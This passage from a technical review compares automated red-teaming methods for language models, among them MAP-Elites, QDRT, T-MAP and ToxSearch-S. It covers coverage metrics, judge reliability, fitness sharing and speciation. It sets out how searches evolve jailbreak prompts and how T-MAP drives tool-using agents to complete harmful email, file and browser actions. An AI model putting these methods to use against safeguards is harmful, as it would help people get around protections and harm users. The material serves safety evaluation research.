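| GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

Coverage here is the share of cells that contain any prompt, even a harmless one. On Gemma, QDRT filled 98% of the cells, but the average harm score in those cells was only about 0.62.

The lead over Rainbow and Ruby Teaming is weak evidence about specialised attackers, because the methods started from different data. Rainbow and Ruby Teaming began with raw test questions. The trained attackers began with data that PAIR had already improved, and they learned to imitate it before the main training. On Llama and Qwen, an attacker with only this imitation training already had a higher QD-Score than Ruby Teaming had at the end of its search.

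The comparison with GFlowNets is much fairer. Wang and colleagues ran each method five times, with the same initial training, judges, and number of evaluations and training steps. QDRT still had one advantage, because its reward is based on the same categories that the scores measure. The researchers therefore had a different model relabel the attack styles. QDRT still led, with QD-Scores of 96.2 against 71.7 on Llama, although the harm scores still came from the original judge.

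The number of attackers seems to matter less than the other changes. On Gemma, the QD-Score was 91.3 with two attackers, 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight. With four attackers, the score ranged from 87.3 to 93.9 depending on how often the program reassigned styles. In experiments on smaller targets, the grid-shaped store and the reward for prompts that fit the requested cell each improved results. Prompts that QDRT found on Gemma also transferred better to larger models, including GPT-5-Chat (2025), than prompts from competing methods did.

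### Which diversity measures reward rewording

RainbowPlus's diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, calculated on single words, so replacing words with synonyms raises it even if the attack is otherwise the same. Dang and colleagues scored only one prompt per cell, because scoring the full collection would have taken too much computing. The score was about 0.84 for both RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming on most targets, but it doesn't measure how varied the thousands of other prompts were. High overlap is still a useful warning of near-copies, as it was when Samvelyan and colleagues removed their filter.

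Ruby Teaming's measures ignore wording. If pᵢ is the share of successful prompts that fall in risk category i, and S is the number of categories, they are

Shannon's evenness = −(sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln S

Simpson's diversity = 1 − (sum of pᵢ²)

Ruby Teaming scored 0.95 and 0.90, and Rainbow Teaming scored 0.89 and 0.87. Rewording a prompt can't raise either number unless it produces a success in a category that had few. But both numbers measure only how evenly the successes are spread across categories, so an archive with one success in each category would have a perfect evenness of 1, and so would an archive with ten near-copies in each.

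Counting cells, as QDRT does, avoids this problem only if the cells stand for different weaknesses. Five of Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles (slang, technical terms, misspellings, word play and uncommon dialects) are ways of rewording a request, so a single request could fill five cells. A developer could test whether these are separate weaknesses by training the target to refuse one of the five prompts and checking which of the others still work.

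## Coverage compared across search methods: three experiments of 2026

Visited coverage is the share of cells in which the search tried at least one prompt, and failure coverage is the share in which it found a failure. MAP-Elites fills an empty cell even with a prompt that the target refused, so the number of filled cells is a poor measure of failures. Three studies from 2026 show that the two kinds of coverage can differ greatly, and that both depend on the grid, the judge and the number of queries as well as on the target.

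### Visited cells and failing cells

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared MAP-Elites with four other search methods on the same grid. A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirect the request is and on how much authority the prompt's supposed writer claims. Each scale has 25 steps, so the grid has 625 cells.

Every method had 15,000 queries per target. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the responses from 0 to 1 in ten harm categories, such as fraud and misinformation, and the highest rating was used as the fitness. A cell counts as failing if its best prompt scores above 0.5. Taking the highest of ten ratings catches many kinds of harm, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless response had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm in each category, it would have an 18% chance of at least one.

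The four rival methods don't use a grid, so Munshi and colleagues sorted those methods' prompts into the cells for comparison. PAIR and TAP both revise earlier attempts, but TAP explores a tree of revisions and drops unpromising branches. GCG optimises a string of characters attached to the prompt, using the model's internals when it can access them. Random search writes prompts without learning from earlier ones. The table covers Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from 2025.

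| Method | Llama-3-8B: visited | Llama-3-8B: failing | GPT-OSS-20B: visited | GPT-OSS-20B: failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394 (63.0%) | 370 (59.2%) | 227 (36.3%) | 146 (23.4%) |
| PAIR | 384 (61.4%) | 291 (46.6%) | 395 (63.2%) | 73 (11.7%) |
| TAP | 261 (41.8%) | 255 (40.8%) | 160 (25.6%) | 68 (10.9%) |
| GCG | 45 (7.2%) | 173 (27.7%) | 217 (34.7%) | 0 |
| Random search | 33 (5.3%) | 30 (4.8%) | 5 (0.8%) | 3 (0.5%) |

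The two GCG figures for Llama can't both be right, because no method can find failures in more cells than it visited.

On Llama, MAP-Elites visited ten more cells than PAIR but found failures in 79 more. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR visited 168 more cells than MAP-Elites but found failures in half as many. GCG visited almost as many cells as MAP-Elites on that target and found no failures. Ranking the methods on GPT-OSS-20B by visited cells alone would put PAIR far ahead and make GCG and MAP-Elites look about equal.

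Failure coverage alone does not show how many cells a search left unvisited. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR visited at least 168 cells that MAP-Elites never reached, so the MAP-Elites archive holds no evidence about them. Munshi and colleagues emphasise a third measure, the share of visited cells that fail. On the same target, this share was 64% for MAP-Elites, 18% for PAIR and 60% for random search, which visited only five cells, three of them failing. Munshi and colleagues take the MAP-Elites share as a sign that the method finds the most informative regions, but the random search result shows that a method can have a high share after visiting very few cells.

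The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the archive. Half of the MAP-Elites variations deliberately shift a prompt along one of the grid's two axes, which the other methods weren't instructed to do. Random search, which Munshi and colleagues treat as MAP-Elites without its archive, also doesn't vary earlier prompts. On Llama, PAIR visited about as many cells as MAP-Elites without using an archive.

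In the reported results, replacing the fitness with a simpler toxicity score changed visited coverage by at most one percentage point, as expected, since a prompt's cell doesn't depend on the response. The mean score fell by 22% on all three targets. Because the drop is the same on each target and the accompanying text explains it by argument, these figures may be estimates and not the results of separate runs.

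### A target that stayed at the threshold

No method found a failing cell against GPT-5-Mini, a 2025 model, and each method's highest score was 0.50. MAP-Elites visited 452 cells (72.3%), its highest coverage on any target. PAIR visited 366 and TAP visited 188.

The finding of zero failing cells depends heavily on the threshold. The elites averaged 0.47 and none exceeded 0.50, so at least 70% of them must have scored above 0.40. A threshold of 0.40 would have produced more than 300 failing cells. Munshi and colleagues describe the responses as consistent refusals, and if so, 0.50 is a sensible threshold. But a scale that scores refusals at nearly 0.50 needs checking against human ratings, which they name as a next step.

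The ceiling might also come from the way the program combines its two judges' ratings. If it averages them, a response that one judge rates 1 and the other rates 0 gets exactly 0.50 and doesn't count as a failure. GCG's prompts also stopped at 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B. Reporting each judge's ratings separately would show whether the judges agreed that the responses were mild or disagreed about whether they were harmful.

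The QD-Score is misleading here because many middling scores add up to more than a smaller number of serious failures. GPT-5-Mini gets 213 and GPT-OSS-20B gets 166, although only GPT-OSS-20B had any failing cells.

### What limited a search to 36 cells

Subhadip Mitra's *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* describes a much smaller search. Its program builds prompts from templates instead of having a language model write them. Each candidate combines one of six strategies, one of six text encodings, a persona and sometimes a second strategy. The archive sorts prompts into 216 cells by strategy, encoding and six ranges of length. Mitra tested four models, with 30 candidates in each of up to 30 generations, or about 900 queries per model. Every prompt contained the same generic placeholder in place of a specific harmful request.

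The search filled 36 cells (16.7%) on each of the four models, and the number levelled off near generation 20. Every strategy succeeded against Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied. Since coverage was the same for both, it probably doesn't reflect how the models behaved. A candidate's cell depends only on its prompt, so the models' responses affect coverage only indirectly, by influencing which candidates become parents.

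The limit therefore seems to lie in the candidates or in the search. Six strategies and six encodings make 36 pairs. The request never changed, so each pair may always have produced a prompt of about the same length, which would fall in only one of the six length ranges. The search would then have filled every cell it could reach, and more queries would not have helped.

Some of the published details don't fit this explanation. If every pair had filled one cell, each strategy would hold six of the 36 cells, or 17%. The reported shares, pooled over the four models, run from 8% to 31%. A strategy with 31% holds about 11 cells but has only six possible pairs, so some of them must have appeared at more than one length. A strategy with 8% holds about three cells, so some of its pairs are missing. On these figures, an average archive contained at most 27 of the 36 pairs, and the search levelled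 off without filling cells that its program could easily have reached. Either way, the 16.7% does not measure how safe the models are.

Mouret and Clune's definition of coverage removes part of this problem. They divide the number of filled cells by the number that could be filled, which they estimate by counting the cells that any run of any method has filled. If Mitra's four searches filled the same 36 cells, each would have 100% coverage by this definition. In Munshi and colleagues' study, the run against GPT-5-Mini shows that prompts can reach at least 452 cells, so the 394 cells visited on Llama are at most 87% of the reachable ones.

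The way prompts are rated can also leave cells empty without anyone noticing. Munshi and colleagues found narrow bands of low scores at claimed-authority levels of roughly 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80 on Llama, with similar bands on the other two models. They interpret these as thresholds at which the models change their behaviour. But the bands could also appear if the rating model tends to give round numbers. Ratings in steps of 0.05 would fall in only 21 of the 25 rows, and three of the four skipped rows lie just below 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, close to the reported bands. A map that doesn't distinguish empty cells from safe ones would then show a safe band where the search had tried very few prompts.

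### Scores that gave selection nothing to follow

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, all six strategies in Mitra's search reached a score of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none exceeded it. Once a cell held a 0.4, it therefore never changed. The program normally picks parents by drawing three elites and taking the best, so the choice is effectively random when all three have the same score. Mitra attributes the uniform scores to the model's habit of redirecting requests without plainly refusing them, and doesn't claim that the model would withstand a larger search.

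The judge may have caused much of this plateau. It looks for common refusal phrases and gives 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an unclear response and 0.8 or 1 for compliance. A polite redirection and a partly harmful answer can both score 0.4. A finer scale, or direct comparisons between responses as in Rainbow Teaming, might have separated them. The placeholder made the problem worse, because a request that names no specific harm gives the target little to comply with.

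Mitra checked 50 responses by hand and estimated that the judge had misclassified about 12%. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could be anywhere between about 6% and 24%. Most errors were evasive answers that the judge had counted as refusals, and Mitra found no refusals counted as compliance. The estimate combines all four models, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method.

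A follow-up shows how much a judge that only detects refusals can overstate success rates. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open model Gemma on 400 specific requests, with about 10,000 queries per run and a language model as the judge. The paper's first version counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates between 34% and 69%. When Mitra also required the response to be harmful, the rates fell to between 12% and 34%.

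The new judge's labels are also questionable. A larger model agreed with 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels that Mitra rechecked, but the two models' overall agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance. The judge may be more reliable on ordinary responses, because the sample consisted of high-scoring ones, where agreement beyond chance is harder to show. But an archive consists largely of high-scoring responses.

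### Agents that use tools

*T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to agents that act through tools such as email or a file system. An agent can do harm as well as write about it. But a prompt that gets past the refusal may still achieve nothing, for example because the agent calls a tool with the wrong settings. The judge therefore places each run on one of four levels:

- Level 0: the agent refuses or calls no tools.
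- Level 1: it calls a tool, but the call fails.
- Level 2: it completes part of the harmful action.
- Level 3: it completes the whole action.

These levels let selection favor attacks that make partial progress, which was not possible with the uniform scores in Mitra's experiment. The archive has eight risk categories and eight attack styles.

1. The program writes and runs a seed prompt for each of the 64 cells.
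2. It picks a parent from the cells where the agent at least attempted a tool call, and a target cell at random.
3. A language model reads the records of both runs. It notes what helped the parent succeed and what held back the prompt now in the target cell.
4. The model writes a new prompt for the target cell from these notes and from a tool call graph. For each pair of consecutive tool calls, the graph stores how often that step worked, how often it failed and why.
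5. The program runs the new prompt and adds its tool calls to the graph. The prompt becomes the elite if it reaches a higher level than the current one. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two runs.

The graph credits a step between two tools regardless of which lineage used it, so every later prompt can use that experience. This is closer to operator credit than to ancestor credit, except that the credit goes to the agent's actions rather than to the edits that produced the prompt.

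The main experiment tested GPT-5-Mini in five environments: running code, Slack messages, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. The search used 300 prompts in each. The table gives averages over the environments, and the two percentages are for the final archive.

| Method | Refused | Harmful action completed | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell, no search | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
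| Repeated new prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Revising each cell's own prompt | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Varying elites without run records | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

Every cell starts with a prompt, so visited coverage is 100% before the search begins, and the third column shows failure coverage. The fourth method follows Rainbow Teaming. It reached twice the failure coverage of revising each cell separately, which suggests that moving prompts between cells helps. Adding the run records raised failure coverage by another 25 points.

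The researchers repeated these tests with three random seeds. Across the five environments, T-MAP averaged about 55% and the Rainbow-style method about 22%, so the Rainbow-style method had scored fairly high by chance in the main comparison. Results in individual environments varied more. In the browser, T-MAP completed the action in 37.5% of cells in the main run but averaged 25.0% across the seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points.

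Removing either source of feedback made the search worse. Without the graph, completed actions fell from 58.4% to 45.7%, and failed tool calls rose from 11.0% to 20.1%. Without the notes on earlier runs, completed actions fell to 49.8% and refusals rose from 11.9% to 15.6%. Judging by the repeated runs, chance typically moves a five-environment average by two or three points, so both drops in completed actions are probably real. The number of distinct successful sequences fell only from 23.9 to about 21, which is weaker evidence that the feedback increases variety.

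The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the prompts, analysed the runs and judged them. Human annotators rated 96 runs and mostly agreed with it (rank correlation 0.83). Where they disagreed about the top level, the judge was usually stricter, and it gave level 2 to 30% of the runs that people put at level 3. All 96 runs came from T-MAP, so the check can't show whether the judge treated the rival methods the same way. The tests ran in sandboxes, without the permission checks and user confirmations that many real systems add.

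### Different cells, the same actions

In *T-MAP*, the researchers warn that archive coverage can overstate the diversity of attacks, because an attacker could fill most of the grid by presenting one sequence of tool calls in many styles. They therefore counted, across all the prompts tested, the distinct sequences of tool calls that completed a harmful action.

This repetition does occur in the reported results. T-MAP's failure coverage of 57.8% corresponds to about 37 cells per environment, but it found only about 22 distinct sequences, so on average at least 15 failing cells repeated a sequence from another cell. The Rainbow-style method had about 21 failing cells and 13 distinct sequences. Both methods found about 0.6 distinct sequences per failing cell, so T-MAP found more sequences mainly because it succeeded in more cells. Its prompts did differ more in wording, with a Self-BLEU of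 0.25 against 0.45.

Tool sequences are also an imperfect measure, because an extra harmless call makes a sequence count as new, and two unrelated harms count as one if they use the same tools in the same order. But rewording alone doesn't make a sequence count as new, and the measure is based on what the agent did, so it is closer to behaviour in Lehman and Stanley's sense than any descriptor in the three grids.

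### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The three studies' main figures are 63.0%, 16.7% and 57.8%. The first two are visited coverage and the third is failure coverage, and that difference alone would make ranking them a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of error to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The studies also differ in the rest of their design.

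| | Munshi and colleagues | Mitra, first study | *T-MAP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptors | Indirectness and claimed authority | Strategy, encoding, length | Risk category, attack style |
| How a prompt gets its cell | A language model rates it | The program uses the candidate's settings and length | The program chooses the cell before writing |
| Cells | 625 | 216 | 64 |
| Judge | Highest of ten harm ratings, two models | List of refusal phrases | One model, four levels |
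| Counts as a failure | Score above 0.5 | Score of 0.8 or more | Completed harmful action |
| Queries | 15,000 per target | Up to 900 per target | 300 per environment |
| Queries per cell | 24 | 4 | 5 |
| Runs in the main comparison | One result per method | One | One, with a three-seed repeat |

The number of queries per cell matters because a cell counts as failing as soon as one prompt in it causes a failure. Suppose every prompt had a 5% chance of causing a failure. The expected failure coverage would be 71% with 24 queries per cell, 23% with five, and 19% with four, even though the target was equally weak in all three cases.

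The choice of descriptors can change the coverage percentage without any new tests. If Mitra had left out prompt length, the grid would have had 36 cells. The same prompts would then have covered all 36 if each pair of values for the other descriptors had filled one cell in the original grid. If the reported shares are right, they would have covered at most three quarters.

GPT-5-Mini appears in two of the studies. Munshi and colleagues found no failing cells among the 452 they visited, whereas T-MAP found failures in 24 to 54 of its 64 cells, depending on the environment. The results are compatible because Munshi and colleagues looked for harmful text in response to a single prompt, while T-MAP looked for harmful actions by an agent with tools and used a different attacker and judge. A developer who had seen only the first result might have considered the model safe to connect to an email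 account.

Coverage depends on the model that writes the attacks, even when the grid, target and budget are fixed. *T-MAP* reports that replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with other attacker models in the code environment lowered failure coverage from 56.2% to between 18.8% and 32.8%. Less capable models wrote poorer prompts, and more cautious ones often refused to write attack prompts.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, but they still need repeated runs. In Mitra's follow-up, three searches of the same Gemma 4 model found copyright failures in 1, 25 and 1 of 36 cells, so a study with a single run could have reported failures in either 3% or 69% of cells.

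## ToxSearch-S: fitness sharing, species and the loss of diversity

A grid can only show differences that its designers thought of. Fitness sharing and speciation keep a population varied without a grid. Fitness sharing lowers the score of candidates with many close neighbours. Speciation sorts similar candidates into groups, or species, and limits how much of the search each group can take over. ToxSearch-S adds species to ToxSearch, the search for toxic responses that illustrated the basic loop in the first section.

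### The sharing formula

The standard formula comes from *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodal Function Optimization* by Goldberg and Richardson (1987):

shared fitness of x = f(x) / [sh(x, y₁) + … + sh(x, yₙ)]

sh(x, y) = 1 − (d(x, y) / σ)^α if d(x, y) is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

Here f(x) is the judge's score, y₁ to yₙ are all members of the population, including x, and d is the distance between two of them. Candidates further apart than the radius σ don't affect each other. The constant α sets how quickly the effect fades with distance, and is usually 1. The sum in the denominator is the niche count, roughly the number of candidates that resemble x.

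Suppose σ is 0.25, and the population contains ten prompts that each score 0.9 and lie 0.01 apart from one another. Each prompt adds 1 to its own niche count and 0.96 to each of the others', so every niche count is 9.64 and every shared fitness is 0.9 / 9.64, or about 0.09. An eleventh prompt scores 0.5 and has no neighbour within the radius. Its niche count is 1, so its shared fitness stays at 0.5, the highest in the population, and selection favours it most as a parent.

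Even with only two near-copies, each would have a shared fitness of 0.46, and the lone prompt would be ahead. But if the search makes copies of the lone prompt, its shared fitness falls too. The two groups balance when their sizes are proportional to their scores. With nine copies of the stronger prompt and five of the weaker one, every prompt has a shared fitness of about 0.1. The stronger group stays larger, but it can't fill the population.

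### Choosing the radius and the distance

The radius determines which prompts count as copies. Paraphrases of one attack all keep their full scores if the radius is too small, and unrelated attacks lower each other's scores if it is too large. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, consider the need to set the radius the method's main flaw, because it requires knowing how far apart the good solutions are before the search has found them. A single radius also assumes that good solutions are evenly spaced.

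Embeddings make the radius harder to choose for prompts. In Song and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, attack prompts with the same goal had an average distance (1 minus their similarity) of 0.28 if they used the same strategy and 0.35 if they used different ones. Prompts with different goals had an average distance of 0.65. With a radius of 0.5, two prompts 0.28 apart would add 0.44 to each other's niche counts, and two prompts 0.35 apart would add 0.30. A prompt that tried a new strategy for the same goal would therefore receive most of the penalty for repeating an old one.

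The program could measure distance between the target's responses instead. This needs no extra queries, because the target answers each prompt before the judge scores it. Sareni and Krähenbühl note that distances based on what a candidate does may work slightly better than distances based on how the program encodes it.

Implicit fitness sharing avoids both choices. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), a study of merging AI models, describes it as competition for limited resources. In red teaming, each test question could be worth one point, split equally among the prompts that succeed on it. Ten near-copies that all succeed on the same nine questions would earn 0.9 points each, while a prompt that is the only one to succeed on a single question would earn 1. However, prompts can earn points only for failures that the test questions cover.

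### How sharing can remove a good group

Fitness sharing can also eliminate the solutions it is supposed to preserve. Suppose a population contains the ten prompts that scored 0.9 and ten weak, unrelated prompts that scored 0.10. If the program ranks all twenty by shared fitness and keeps ten, it discards every strong prompt, because each has a shared fitness of only 0.09.

Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019) proved in *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation* that this kind of extinction can occur. In the simple problem they used, candidates are strings of ones and zeros, and a string's fitness is its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is greater. The two best solutions are therefore all ones and all zeros. With one new candidate per round, a population of two could fail to find both, but any population of three or more found both in a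 reasonable expected time. Adding many candidates per round could make a whole group die out. In their simulations, the search succeeded when the number of new candidates per round was less than half the population size and almost always failed when it was at least the population size.

Red-teaming programs often test prompts in batches, so they could run into this problem. A program could avoid it by removing one prompt at a time and recalculating the niche counts each time, since the shared fitness of the remaining copies rises as their group shrinks. Clearing, a related method that Sareni and Krähenbühl describe, preserves the full fitness of the best few members of each group and sets the fitness of the others to zero.

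### No direct test in red teaming

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of fitness sharing in language-model red teaming that compares the same search with and without it. The closest comparison is in *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026), where language models evolved mathematical functions for testing optimisation software. Sharing increased the functions' distance from their nearest neighbours, more so with GPT-5 Nano than with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

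This shows that sharing can work when a language model writes the variants. But the researchers measured variety using the same features as the sharing formula, so some increase was to be expected. Also, a program can calculate the features of a mathematical function exactly, while people disagree about which features distinguish one kind of model failure from another.

### Species in ToxSearch-S

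ToxSearch-S leaves the scores of crowded prompts unchanged and restricts which prompts can stay in the population and become parents. Shelar and Desell introduced it at GECCO 2026, a conference on evolutionary computation. It adds these steps to the basic loop:

1. The highest-scoring prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool, where similar prompts can later form a new species. The distance is 70% prompt embedding and 30% the difference between the responses' scores on eight measures, such as insults and threats.
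2. If the leaders of two species come too close to each other, the species merge.
3. Each species holds at most 25 prompts. When it has more, the program moves the lowest scorers to an archive, where they can't become parents.
4. If a species has supplied parents without improving its best score for seven generations, the program freezes it. A frozen species keeps its prompts but supplies no more parents.
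5. The program chooses parents by species. In a later version, it normally takes two from one species picked at random. When the best score has stopped rising it takes one parent from each of three random species, and when the average score stops rising it takes three from the best species.

The capacity limit works much like clearing, because the 26th-best prompt in a species cannot reproduce, however high its score. Because the search chooses species at random, a species with three members supplies parents as often as one with 25. MAP-Elites protects its cells in a similar way, but people define those cells in advance, whereas species form around whatever the search finds.

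### Leaders and chains of neighbours

Grouping around a leader keeps a species compact because every member must be close to the same prompt. DBSCAN, an alternative clustering method, treats a prompt as a core point if enough others lie within a set radius. It joins core points that are within that radius of each other and adds their remaining neighbours to the group. Two members can therefore be far apart if a chain of similar prompts connects them.

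Suppose four prompts, W1 to W4, lie on a line, each 0.08 from the next, and the radius is 0.10. Their scores decrease from W1 to W4. Under leader grouping, W2 joins W1, but W3 is 0.16 away from W1 and goes into the pool, where it later forms a second species with W4. Under chain grouping, all four belong to one species, although W1 and W4 are 0.24 apart.

In November 2026, Shelar and Desell tested both methods on 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. With embedding distance, the largest chain-based species held 14% of the grouped prompts at a radius of 0.10, 54% at 0.15 and 96% at 0.20. The largest leader-based species held 6% to 8% at the same radii. Chain-based species are much more sensitive to the radius because a few prompts between two topics are enough to join the topics into one species.

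Shelar and Desell also tried a distance based on implication. A language model estimated whether each of two prompts implied the other, and the distance was small only if both did. Chains built on this measure put 96% of the grouped prompts into one species, even at a radius of 0.10. After checking ancestry, embeddings and disputed cases by hand, they judged 80.6% of the grouped prompts to be in a species dominated by another topic. The figure was 1.7% for chains based on embeddings. For leader grouping, it was 6.6% with the implication measure and 0.14% with embeddings.

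### Results with equal generations and equal budgets

All the ToxSearch-S experiments used Llama 3.1 8B both to write the prompts and to answer them, so the comparisons between search methods are more informative than the success levels.

The GECCO paper compared ToxSearch-S with plain ToxSearch over five runs each. ToxSearch-S reached a top toxicity score of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for ToxSearch, and the median score of its top ten prompts was 0.66, compared with 0.45. Its prompts also covered more topics. The top scores are weak evidence because each is the single best result from five runs, and another passage gives the ToxSearch-S peak as 1.0. Shelar and Desell ran both methods for 50 generations but did not fix the number of prompts each method could test, so ToxSearch-S may have tested more.

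The advantage disappeared when the budgets were equal. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran ToxSearch-S, ToxSearch and RainbowPlus seven times each, with 1,000 evaluated prompts per run. ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak score and RainbowPlus the highest, although the differences could be due to chance. Over the whole run, the best score so far was reliably lower for ToxSearch-S than for each of the other two methods. Species may need longer to help, and Shelar and Desell point out that many had not yet stalled when the budget ran out.

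The two measures of variety in that study favoured different methods. Among the 50 most toxic prompts, RainbowPlus had the largest average embedding distance, while ToxSearch-S had more clusters. Shelar and Desell interpret the clusters as separate pockets of harmful behaviour. However, a cluster required at least three prompts close together, so 50 unrelated prompts would have counted as zero clusters. A high count therefore shows that the search found several groups of similar prompts, but not necessarily more kinds of failure.

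The study's clearest gain was speed. Running four processes in parallel cut the median run time from 12.8 hours to 4.0, with no detectable change in peak toxicity.

### Ten runs of each version

The November comparison is the most careful test of species so far. Shelar and Desell tested each of the two grouping methods with each of the two distances, and added a fifth version without species, which chose parents from the high scorers in the whole population. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 evaluated prompts, all from the same 50 seeds. Fitness was the score for illicit content from OpenAI's moderation tool, reduced by 15% when the target refused. The main outcome was the average fitness of the 50 best prompts in a run.

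| Version | Median top-50 fitness | Median number of species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts | Median number of species with a prompt scoring at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leaders | 0.69 | 89 | 4% | 2 |
| Embeddings, chains | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% | 3 |
| Implication, leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% | 2 |
| Implication, chains | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% | 1 |
| No species | 0.60 | none | none | none |

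Both chain-based versions had the highest median, but the data don't show that chains are better than leaders, because the 95% intervals for the difference include zero. The estimated advantage of chains was 0.050 with embeddings (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with the implication measure (95% interval −0.004 to 0.315). These estimates differ from the gaps between the medians in the table (0.11 and 0.17), probably because they compare averages.

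Shelar and Desell give no interval for the comparison with the version without species. If this comparison was about as noisy as the others, the chain-based versions' lead of 0.20 may be real, but the leader-based versions' leads of 0.09 and 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

Even if the lead is real, it might not come from keeping separate species. The version that used chains and the implication measure had nearly all its grouped prompts in one species, and in four of its ten runs, all of them. It was close to having no species, yet its median was 0.80 instead of 0.60.

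Freezing is one possible explanation. The giant species freezes after seven generations without improving, and nearly all the parents must then come from the ungrouped prompts, which included many of this version's top scorers. The rules for keeping prompts may also matter. Leader grouping archives prompts that exceed a species' capacity or fall outside its radius, while chain grouping keeps everything. Shelar and Desell therefore say the experiment compares complete systems, not just grouping methods.

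The results also show a weakness in how ToxSearch-S treats unusual prompts. In the version with embeddings and leaders, about half of the 2,000 prompts ended up in the ungrouped pool, and an average species had about seven members. The program treats the pool as one species when it chooses parents. If it gives every eligible species the same chance, a member of an average active species is more than a hundred times as likely to become a parent as a prompt in the pool. Fitness sharing would instead favour a prompt without neighbours.

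### What the number of species shows

The counts of 89, 55, 60.5 and 2 are medians over ten runs. They show how many groups each method divided the population into, not how many failures it found. Of the 89 species in a typical run with embeddings and leaders, only two contained a prompt that scored at least 0.8. The version with embeddings and chains had 55 species, but three of them contained such a prompt.

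The number of species can also change when the target and the search rules stay the same. In the distributed study, runs with four parallel processes ended with more species than runs with one or two, without a reliable increase in peak toxicity. Shelar and Desell attribute this to how the program combined results from processes that finished at different times. A red team that counted each species as a separate weakness would therefore have reported more weaknesses in the same target when it ran four processes.

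The content of the species is more informative. Among species whose best prompt scored between 0.9 and 1.0, the version with embeddings and chains had 21 species on 20 topics. In that range, the version with the implication measure and chains had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics. The two had the same median fitness, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the difference. But Shelar and Desell labelled each prompt's topic mainly by the seed it descended from, so the 20 topics may not represent 20 different ways for the model to fail.

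### Why the best prompts became more alike

The best prompts became more similar during the search in all five versions. Shelar and Desell measured this with an embedding model that was not used to form the species. Neither grouping method reliably slowed this loss of diversity. At the end of the search, the average distance between top prompts was 0.049 higher with chains than with leaders when the species used embeddings (interval −0.025 to 0.122), and 0.023 lower when they used implication (interval −0.113 to 0.066).

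Part of the decline comes from how diversity was measured. Each run started with exactly 50 seeds, which were harmful questions on many topics from four public datasets, so the first top 50 contained all of them. Variety was likely to fall as soon as better prompts replaced some of the seeds. The species rules also control only which prompts become parents, so one productive species can fill many places in the top 50. A stricter test would compare the final top 50 with the 50 best prompts from a search that chose its parents at random.

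Research on trained attackers suggests why success and variety conflict. As described earlier, Tava found that an attacker rewarded only for success kept about 62% of its initial variety. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), investigated the cause. Variety fell faster when Tava stopped the defending model from learning alongside the attacker. After 12 training updates, the attacker had about 50% of its initial variety, compared with 89% when the defender kept learning. This is evidence against the explanation that variety fell because the defender had learned to block all but a few attacks.

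The attacker's reward seems a more likely cause. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. An attacker that learns only from success will therefore drift towards its past successes, even if other attacks would also work. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain. An evolutionary search usually attacks a fixed target, so it is closer to the condition where variety fell faster. However, selection among prompts may work differently from training.

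*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity reward sometimes produced an attacker that was both more successful on unfamiliar tasks and more varied, but in other runs training collapsed and the attacker performed very poorly. The study's more successful trained attackers also tended to be more varied, so greater success doesn't always reduce variety. On average, though, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers.

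### Applying sharing to inherited credit

Fitness sharing could also limit the credit that an ancestor earns from many descendants that all show the same failure. One possible rule divides each descendant's score by the number of that ancestor's descendants in the same niche, then adds the results to get the ancestor's shared credit. None of these studies tested this rule, and the numbers used to illustrate it below are invented.

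| Ancestor | Descendants | Sum of scores | Average score | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Eight in niche 1, each scoring 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.90 | 8 × (0.9 / 8) = 0.90 |
| H | Two in niche 2, scoring 0.6 and 0.4, and one in niche 3, scoring 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.6 / 2 + 0.4 / 2 + 0.5 = 1.00 |

A program that chose the ancestor with the highest sum or average, as in clade credit, would pick G as the next parent, but with shared credit it picks H. Another copy of G's attack would leave G at 0.90. If H's next child opened a fourth niche with a score of 0.3, H would rise to 1.30.

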